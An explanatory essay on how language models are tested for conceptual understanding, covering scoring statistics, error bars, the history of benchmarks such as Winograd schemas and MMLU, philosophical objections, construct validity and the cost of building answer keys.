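# Testing whether language models understand concepts by prompting them and scoring their answers

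## What the test consists of

Testing whether a language model understands a concept usually means asking it questions about the concept and counting how many of its answers match an answer key. Researchers and companies use the scores to compare models and to support claims that a model understands law, arithmetic or poetry.

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its developers set its internal numbers by training it on a very large amount of text. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities it has assigned, adds it to the text and repeats. The tester supplies the initial text, called the prompt, which contains the question and any instructions or worked examples.

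*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) defines a concept as a compact, reusable piece of knowledge, such as a rule or category, that determines what counts as a valid instance in many contexts. Bayes' rule is a concept in this sense, but a single fact, a named person, or a broad topic such as medicine is not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between the haiku, which comes with rules for classifying poems, and the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, a fact with no such rules.

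The reference answer is the answer recorded as correct for a question. All the reference answers together make up the answer key.

### Four questions about the haiku

Schools usually define a haiku as a poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Traditional Japanese haiku have further requirements, such as a word that points to the season, so a tester must choose one rule before recording any answers. The four tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues used in their tests all suit the haiku.

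The tester can ask the model to define the concept. For example, the prompt is "What is a haiku?", the reference answer is a poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and a grader decides whether the model's answer means the same thing.

One possible task is classifying a poem. The prompt contains "Rain on the tin roof / the dog lifts her head to hear / and goes back to sleep", followed by the question "Is this a haiku?" The reference answer is "yes", and a simple program can compare the model's answer with it.

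The task can be to write a haiku, for example about a railway station. An answer key cannot list every correct answer because there are too many possible haiku on that subject, so the grader applies the rule for haiku by counting syllables.

The model can also be given a faulty example to repair. Suppose it has to turn a poem into a haiku by changing the middle line, "the old dog lifts her head to hear", which has eight syllables. Deleting "old" works, but so do many other changes, so the grader again has to check the answer against the rule.

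### The score and its margin of error

Give each answer a mark of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and write aᵢ for the mark on question i. On a test of n questions, the agreement score is

s = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

A model that gets 90 of 100 haiku questions right has s = 0.90, or 90%.

Another 100 questions would probably have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the tester could have asked. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the score on the whole pool:

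SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

For a score of 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so here it runs from about 84% to 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Some of the variation comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second run. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores, although this reduces only the variation between runs.

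The formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which runs from about 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20.

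A larger error arises when the questions are not independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems built from templates, with the details changed in each problem. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals computed as if the problems were independent contained the model's score on the whole pool about half the time. A tester who writes ten haiku and makes ten variants of each therefore has far less evidence than 100 separate poems would give.

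Interpreting the score also requires knowing how well guessing would do. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right and about a quarter of four-option questions, while random text is almost never a haiku. A chance-corrected score, (s − c) / (1 − c), puts such tasks on one scale, where s is the raw score and c is the score that guessing would give. A raw score of 90% becomes 0.80 on yes-or-no questions and 0.87 on four-option questions.

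### From the score to the concept

Anyone who hears that a model scored 90% on haiku questions and concludes that it understands haiku has made an inference in three steps:

1. From these answers to similar questions: the model would do about as well on other questions of the same sort.
2. From similar questions to every use of the concept: it would also do well at defining, classifying, writing and repairing haiku, on any subject and in any wording.
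3. From use to a concept held in the model: something inside the model carries the rule, and the correct answers come from it.

Ordinary statistics covers only the first. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are sufficient for it. The test questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. Even then, the range of questions that count as "similar" can be narrow. The paper cites a team that rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking stayed the same. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected.

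A standard error can't justify generalizing from the score to every use of the concept. If all 100 questions ask for definitions, the score predicts how the model will do on further definitions, but not whether it can write a poem with the right number of syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues use exams as an example. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another such sample, but applying the result to other tasks requires a further assumption. That assumption is usually safe for people when the questions are well chosen (they call a set of such questions a keystone), because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

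Drawing a conclusion about the model itself is harder still. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) sets out a strict standard from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Philosophers dispute whether a claim of understanding has to meet that standard, and in practice few testers consider the question. Freiesleben observes that the only validity conditions well known in language model research are the statistical ones. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report test results as if they were the capability itself.

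The inference can be wrong in two ways. In a false positive, a model passes the test for a concept it does not have. If a test mixes 50 haiku with 50 sonnets, a model that answers "yes" to anything with three lines scores 100%. If the sonnets are replaced with three-line poems that have the wrong syllable counts, the same model scores 50%, which is chance. In a false negative, a model fails the test for a concept it does have. It may apply the syllable rule correctly but count "fire" as one syllable where the author of the answer key counted two, or it may reply "It certainly is" to a grading program that looks for the word "yes". Adding more questions of the same kind fixes neither error. With a million questions, the standard error at a score of 90% would be 0.03 percentage points, but the model that only counts lines would still pass.

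### How the practice developed

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The test gives the model only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" works half the time. Levesque also excluded pairs that could be solved by word association, such as one that relied on "racecar" and "fast" appearing together. He expected the remaining pairs to require common sense.

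*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how systems' scores on the challenge rose. The only formal competition, in 2016, drew six systems, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In May 2019, a system built on a pretrained language model scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November, another system had reached 90.1%, compared with roughly 95% for people.

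Part of the explanation is that word association could settle some sentences it was not meant to settle. Other researchers found 37 of these among the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and roofs are the sort of thing people repair. But 37 sentences are too few to account for the result. A system that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, and one that scored 90.1% must have answered at least 88% of the others correctly. Kocijan and colleagues also report a study that attributed the high scores to lenient scoring and leakage from the training data, and found that scores dropped significantly after correcting for both. The sample was large enough, since 100 sentences are plenty to tell 50% from 95%, but the inference from these sentences to common sense in general was weak. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped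 to build the challenge, concluded that solving the sentences is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that the contest would lead people to develop clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence.

Fill-in-the-blank tests were a more direct way to test knowledge. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It turns recorded facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They defined knowing a fact as filling in the blank correctly, so a correct answer shows knowledge by definition. BERT-large, a leading model of the time, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation got 22%.

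Petroni and colleagues saw that their scores could be too high or too low. BERT-large might have learned which names occur together without understanding them. But rewording a sentence sometimes produced a correct answer that the model hadn't given before, so they treated their scores as a lower bound. The answer key lowered the scores further. For "Birds have ___", it listed "feathers", so the model got no credit for its first choice, "wings".

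Exam-style tests came next. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams for students and professionals. Each question has four options, and in the original version the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability of coming next. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, which is 0.25 after correction for chance. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%. They also found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but failed to apply it, completing "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

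Current models have caught up with the experts. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, puts the leading ones above 88% on MMLU, and Mancoridis and Hitzig count it among the saturated tests, on which scores are so near the maximum that they hardly distinguish one good model from another. Successors designed to be harder have also become outdated quickly. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations. In October 2026 the company replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its main index with a refined set of 1,000 questions and removed saturated questions from another test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

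The basic design has hardly changed. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,228 questions on recall, concepts and application and scored the replies against reference answers. Although the title uses the word "understanding", they argue in the text that the scores reflect observed performance and not underlying competence.

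## Deciding what a good score should prove

How much evidence a tester needs depends on the claim that the score has to support. An editor who wants a program to sort haiku from other poems only needs to know that it will keep sorting them correctly. Someone who asks whether the program understands poetry needs to know much more. The three steps from score to concept each end in a claim about the model, and people often make a fourth claim that is stronger still. From weakest to strongest, they are:

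1. The model will answer similar questions about as well.
2. The model can use the concept across tasks, from defining haiku to repairing them.
3. The model represents the concept and uses that representation. Some pattern in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) carries information about whether a poem fits the rule, and its answers depend on that pattern.
4. The model understands the concept as a person does. Its grasp of haiku resembles a human reader's, which may include knowing what rain is and why anyone would write about it.

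Fresh questions can test whether the model will answer similar ones, and new tasks can test whether it can use the concept more widely. The claim about representation needs a definition first, because machine learning researchers use "representation" for almost anything that happens between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a stricter account, in which an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behavior that holds up when minor details change, and the state helps cause that behavior.

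Yetman measures the information in a state R about a feature z as mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If half the poems on a test are haiku, the uncertainty about whether any one poem is a haiku is 1 bit. A state that always distinguishes haiku from other poems carries 1 bit of information, and one that correctly distinguishes 90% of each group carries about 0.53 bits. A state can carry information that the model never uses, so Yetman adds the other conditions.

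A model that meets all four can still do badly. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto. A driver who has the map but holds it the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

Researchers don't agree on what the claim about human understanding means. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz divide understanding into several kinds. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) cites a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed, and 49% disagreed, that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power.

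### The case for judging by answers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has only learned to repeat it. In his example, an examiner discusses a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day and asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

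The examiner bases each question on the previous answer, so a prepared speech would soon fail. A fixed list of 100 questions doesn't have this advantage. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research center CHIA, says the Turing test has been largely abandoned as a formal benchmark (a standard set of questions with a scoring rule), though it still influences debates about AI.

One philosophical tradition treats understanding as an ability. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that saying people know how to play chess describes what they can do, rather than reporting a hidden event in their minds. Ludwig Wittgenstein likewise noted that the word "understand" is closely related to "can". On this view, someone who can recognize, write, explain and repair haiku in all sorts of circumstances understands haiku, and there is nothing further to discover. Evidence that a model can use the concept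 across tasks would then be evidence that it understands the concept. The evidence would have to be broad, though, because classifying 100 poems is a very small part of that ability.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, make a related argument about models that write out intermediate steps before answering. These models learn to imitate people thinking aloud, try out lines of reasoning and correct some of their own errors. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this imitation is a form of reasoning, and that the label "stochastic parrot", a 2021 description of language models as stitching together phrases by probability, no longer fits. But they also think a model can reason this way without fully understanding the concepts involved, and they expect the reasoning to be brittle. Their argument therefore supports crediting models with an ability more than with human understanding.

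The most practical argument is that people have no other way of judging each other. Universities, for example, award degrees without inspecting students' brains. Turing called the assumption that other people think a polite convention, and he saw no reason not to extend it to a machine that answered equally well. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a recent version of the argument, whose proponents say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide.

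But an examiner who passes a student relies on more than the answers. The examiner knows that the student can't have memorized most of the internet, and that other students with similar answers have usually gone on to apply what they learned. The argument for keystones, the small sets of questions that expose any human misunderstanding, relies on the same background knowledge. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI instead of treating success on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits. Their objection still allows testers to judge models by their answers, provided that they choose questions that account for how models go wrong.

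### The case against

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker might have written, without understanding the language. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

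A common reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the person memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, the person would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics reply that the memorized program might produce understanding that the person doesn't share. Both sides rely on intuitions about a case unlike any that people have encountered.

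Searle's argument, if correct, counts against the room having human understanding, but not against the weaker claims a tester might make. Searle grants that the answers are good, so the room can answer similar questions and use concepts across tasks. It may even represent those concepts. If one of the rules involves counting syllables and writing down the total for a later step, that total could meet all of Yetman's conditions.

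Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment is a problem for anyone who infers from a model's answers that it represents a concept. Block imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation of a given length, such as an hour. A machine then finds the conversation so far in the list and gives the next line. It would pass any test that fits within the hour, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers', because the machine is a lookup table that only retrieves stored answers.

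Hector Levesque, who proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, replied in 2009 that a table of this kind would be impossibly large. His example was a table for adding twenty ten-digit numbers. With a separate entry for every such problem, it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A book that fits in a room must therefore contain a method of addition, and someone who has learned to follow that method has learned to add. A table for conversation would also be too large. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ different exchanges of 100 words.

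Block had anticipated the objection. He was arguing about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only had to be conceivable. Levesque's reply is more useful to a tester, who deals with machines that exist. But it applies only to open-ended questions, because a table can cover a published test of 100 questions with just 100 entries.

Yetman describes two experiments that count against the lookup-table view of actual models. In the first, researchers trained a small language model on move sequences from the board game Othello without telling it the rules. The training data left out a quarter of the possible game tree, but the test games came from the whole tree. The model chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, including in positions that the training games could not have reached. In the second experiment, researchers gave a model 60 examples pairing color names with numerical codes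 and asked it to name further colors. The correct name was among its top three choices 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the researchers rotated the whole color space, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colors stayed the same, and 13% when they shuffled the pairs randomly.

A defender of the lookup view can say that models retrieve approximately, by grouping similar inputs and giving them similar answers. Yetman replies that the groups themselves represent features of the input. That may be right, but it matters which features they represent. If a model groups poems by the number of lines, it represents that number, but this doesn't mean it represents the rule for haiku, which the tester was asking about.

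In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, can't learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns things outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages. It manages small talk well enough to impersonate one of them. But when the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

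Current models can give sensible advice about bears. Their training text contains far more about the world than two islanders' messages, and many models train on images as well, so the octopus is a poor guide to what models can do. But Bender and Koller's argument about meaning depends on their definition of meaning, not on their prediction about the octopus. Someone who thinks that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words will reject that definition.

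Christiansen and colleagues tested whether models learn how concepts are related. They compared the numerical vectors that models use to encode 20,000 common words with vectors built from WikiData, a database of facts about how things are related. They fitted a mapping between the two on 80% of the words and tested it on the other 4,000. For the best model, the mapping placed more than 60% of words among the 50 nearest neighbors of the correct WikiData entry, compared with 1.25% by chance. Larger models generally did better. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that the models partly understand language. The result shows that text alone can teach a model much of how concepts are organized, but not that models use this organization when they answer questions. It also can't show that a model's concepts are connected to real things, because WikiData has no direct contact with those things either.

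### Performance and competence

In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work along a memorized route when she gets a call asking her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven there from her current location, but she arrives home with them. Yetman argues that her success doesn't prove she had a map, on her phone or in her head. Maha could have tried every road until she found the school, or followed a habit, such as taking every right turn, that happened to lead there. Failure wouldn't prove that she had no map either, because roadworks might have blocked the way or the map might have contained a small error.

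Yetman concludes that no behavior can establish by itself whether a representation is present. Linguists and psychologists draw a similar distinction between performance, what someone does on a given occasion, and competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. Performance can exceed competence when a shortcut works, and fall short of it when something unrelated gets in the way. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives an example from robotics. A controller that researchers restricted to two settings, fully on and fully off, scored as well as conventional controllers on standard simulated tasks, although such jerky control could damage a real machine.

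Behavior is still useful evidence. Yetman accepts that the Othello and color results make a pure lookup table highly implausible in those cases. If Maha also finds her way from ten other starting points, with different roads closed each time, the right-turn habit is no longer a serious explanation. Testers learn the most from behavior when they choose situations in which the rival explanations predict different results.

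The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued for borrowing this approach from the study of animals and infants. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her view that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and that AI works through non-human mechanisms. She makes the argument in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. Mitchell considers rigorous methods more important than harder benchmarks. She asks researchers to watch for their tendency to see human traits in machines, test rival explanations, vary the questions, look for the mechanism behind an answer, separate performance from competence, and study errors.

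Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 found no trickery, and Hans could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was responding to small, involuntary changes of expression that signaled when to stop tapping. Asking him more sums in the original way would not have revealed this, and his correct answers would have made it seem more certain that he could do arithmetic.

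Controls can take years to get right. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and most then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behavior. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hinderer. The first team disputed the new version of the experiment, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential to science and regrets that they are rare in AI.

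Mitchell's own group tested competence with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, for both the rule and the finished grid. When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that represented colors in the text version of the puzzles. Scoring only the grids would therefore have overstated how often the models found the intended concept, provided the rules they stated were the ones they used. Mitchell supports that assumption by pointing out that the stated rules nearly always matched the models' grids, even when the grids were wrong, although a model could also have made up a matching rule afterwards.

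When the models were given pictures instead of numbers, the error was sometimes the opposite. They could state the intended rule but produced the wrong grid because they misjudged its dimensions. Mitchell also cites a 2024 study of small language models by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. The probabilities the models gave to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones, but they did poorly when asked to judge the sentences explicitly. Scoring only the explicit answers would have produced a false negative.

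### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call such a property a construct, and a test's construct validity is how well it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the classic account of construct validity in 1955. They argued that when no single observation can define a property, researchers have to validate a test by checking a network of predictions. For example, a theory of anxiety may predict that scores rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment. If they don't, there is a problem with the test or the theory.

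Two especially useful predictions are that tests of the same property will agree with each other, and that they will agree less closely with tests of other properties. Suppose 50 models take a test of classifying haiku, a test of writing them and a quiz on capital cities. A correlation of 0.8 between the models' rankings on the two haiku tests would be convergent evidence, and a correlation of only 0.3 between the quiz and each haiku test would be discriminant evidence. If the quiz also correlated at 0.8 with the haiku tests, all three might be measuring something general, such as model size.

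*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of benchmarks provide such evidence. Its 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' judgments are imperfect, since two people assessing the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

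Bean and colleagues also show how a sound test can support one claim and not another. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring how well models solve such problems, but they are less comfortable with treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The choice of questions can also limit what a score supports. Exams that ban calculators tend to use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

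In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues looked directly for convergent and discriminant evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They analyzed 48 of the benchmarks, after removing those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Tests of knowledge agreed with one another, as did tests of reasoning, which is convergent evidence. But the study found little discriminant evidence, because tests of knowledge often agreed just as closely with tests of reasoning. A single ability score also predicted models' answers to individual questions almost as well as separate scores for knowledge and reasoning.

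Two benchmarks were also more likely to rank models alike if they shared a scoring format than if they were meant to test the same concept. In a joint analysis, the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. BBQ, which developers use to test for social bias, seemed to measure reasoning instead. Its accuracy scores correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model that reasons badly might answer "John" even if it isn't biased.

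Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they made no correction for general ability, which could make knowledge and reasoning look more alike than they are. Ryan Othniel Kearns tackles this problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis released in 2026. The standard statistical model in psychology is

x = Lf + e

where x is a list of test scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L records how strongly each ability affects each test, and e is error. Applied to language models, this approach tends to find one dominant ability. In an earlier analysis of 591 models, a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such a factor is largely a stand-in for the size of the model, a complication that doesn't arise when psychologists test people.

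In his alternative, a language model's size can influence its hidden abilities, which influence its scores, with some error. This approach fitted results from a large public leaderboard better than the standard statistical model did. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than a rival method that uses a few numbers summarizing a language model's scores on other tests. This makes it easier to say that several tests share something more specific than general ability, though what they share could still be a shortcut. If every haiku test in a collection mixed haiku with sonnets, a language model that counted lines would do well on all of them, and the analysis would show a consistent ability.

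### How much a pass should count

A worked example with invented numbers shows why the rival explanations matter so much. Suppose that a model is equally likely to have the concept of haiku or to lack it, and that 95% of models with the concept pass a certain test. How likely is a model that passes to have the concept? The answer depends on how many models without the concept pass as well. Bayes' rule gives

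P(concept | pass) = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the probability before the test, h is the pass rate among models with the concept and f is the pass rate among models without it. If f is 5%, the result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 95%. If f is 60%, it is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30), or about 61%.

| Pass rate without the concept | Probability of the concept after a pass | Probability after a fail |
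|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

If nearly every model that has a concept passes a test, but so do 60% of models that lack it, passing is weak evidence that a model has the concept, but failing is strong evidence that it doesn't. Failing would be weaker evidence if an awkward answer format lowered the pass rate of models with the concept to 60%. If 5% of models without the concept still passed, and half of all models had the concept, a model that failed would have about a 30% chance of having it.

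In practice nobody knows these rates, because there is no set of models known to have or lack the concept. A tester can still work out whether a model using a particular shortcut would pass. For example, replacing the sonnets in a haiku test with three-line poems that aren't haiku stops models that only count lines from passing, but doesn't stop a model that has memorized the answers.

A second test helps only if it fails models that passed the first without having the concept. A model that has passed the test with the 60% rate has a 61% probability of having the concept. Suppose it then passes a second test, which 95% of models with the concept also pass. If the same shortcut works on both tests, and 90% of the models that passed the first without the concept also pass the second, the probability rises only to 63%. If the second test blocks the shortcut and only 10% of those models pass,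 the probability rises to 94%. Varying the wording, checking for memorized answers, comparing definitions with use and examining the model's activations are all attempts to lower the pass rate among models without the concept.

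## Obtaining reference answers and grading against them

Every agreement score depends on an answer key, which people usually make. They write or collect questions, decide on the right answers, compare their decisions and settle disagreements. A mistake at any stage can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Questions and annotators

Testing a concept requires many examples and non-examples of it. Mancoridis and colleagues obtained these differently for each of their three subjects. For literature, they wrote some examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. For game theory, they recruited economics doctoral students to write true and false examples. For psychological biases, they collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists through Upwork, a freelance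 marketplace, to judge them.

Annotators are people who label examples. The cheapest are crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. They can judge anything that most adults know, but some take shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" in a reading test that includes deliberately unanswerable questions. A worker had made it by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

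Few crowd workers could say whether a game has a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. Experts can, but they cost more, so researchers often label the data themselves. However, they know which result they are hoping for, which could bias their labels. Mancoridis and colleagues graded all 224 of the models' definitions themselves because grading some of them required specialized knowledge. To pass, a definition of the Shakespearean sonnet had to give the rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter.

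*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used expert scores as its key, which took more work to produce. German ninth-graders had explained why an astronaut can't hear a colleague shouting in space but can hear him faintly once their helmets touch. One expert scored all 116 explanations as inconsistent with the science (0), partly consistent (1) or consistent (2), following written rules that excluded language quality. A second expert trained on sample answers and then independently scored about a third of the explanations. Six more experts all scored the same eight explanations.

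### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each decide whether 100 poems are haiku.

| | Ben: haiku | Ben: not haiku | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: haiku | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana: not haiku | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 85 poems, but two people labeling at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

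Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator used "haiku" as often as they actually did, but at random. So pₑ = (0.50 × 0.45) + (0.50 × 0.55) = 0.50, and κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. Like the chance-corrected score, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

The same 85% agreement means much less when the concept is rare. If Ana calls 10 poems haiku and Ben calls 9 haiku, with only 2 poems in common, they still agree on 85 of the 100 poems because both reject 83. Chance agreement is now 0.828 and kappa is about 0.13, so they agree on what counts as a haiku only slightly more than they would by chance.

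*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappa among annotators checking exam questions for errors. Across five subjects, it ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic, where fixed rules decide what is right. Feser and Tschisgale report a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, of 0.92 between their two main experts.

Agreement doesn't make the labels correct. If Ana and Ben both believe that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, they will agree perfectly and be wrong. Adding annotators doesn't fix mistakes they all share. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 97% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is still right only 90% of the time.

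Mancoridis and colleagues settled disputes among their psychologists by majority vote. Discussing disagreements takes longer than voting but can reveal that someone misread a text. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers audited 400 pairs of cases separately, without seeing the reference answers. They then resolved their disagreements by checking the text and wrote down their reasons.

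### What a test of concepts costs

A test with 32 concepts, the number that Mancoridis and colleagues used, and 100 examples of each has 3,200 examples to label. If three annotators label every example, spend 3 minutes on each label and earn $50 an hour, the work takes 3,200 × 3 × 3 = 28,800 minutes, or 480 hours, and costs $24,000. The number of examples per concept can't be cut very far, because a model could get two or three poems right by following any of many wrong rules. Having one annotator label every example and a second check only a third of the labels would reduce the cost to about $10,700.

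Testers can reuse these labels for every new model. Mancoridis and colleagues needed only 290 labeled examples for their classification task. A program compared seven models' answers with them, producing 2,030 of the 3,159 labels in their benchmark. Free-text answers cost more to grade because every model writes different ones. If the invented test also asked for 20 written answers per concept, three graders working at the same pace would need another 96 hours, or $4,800, for each model.

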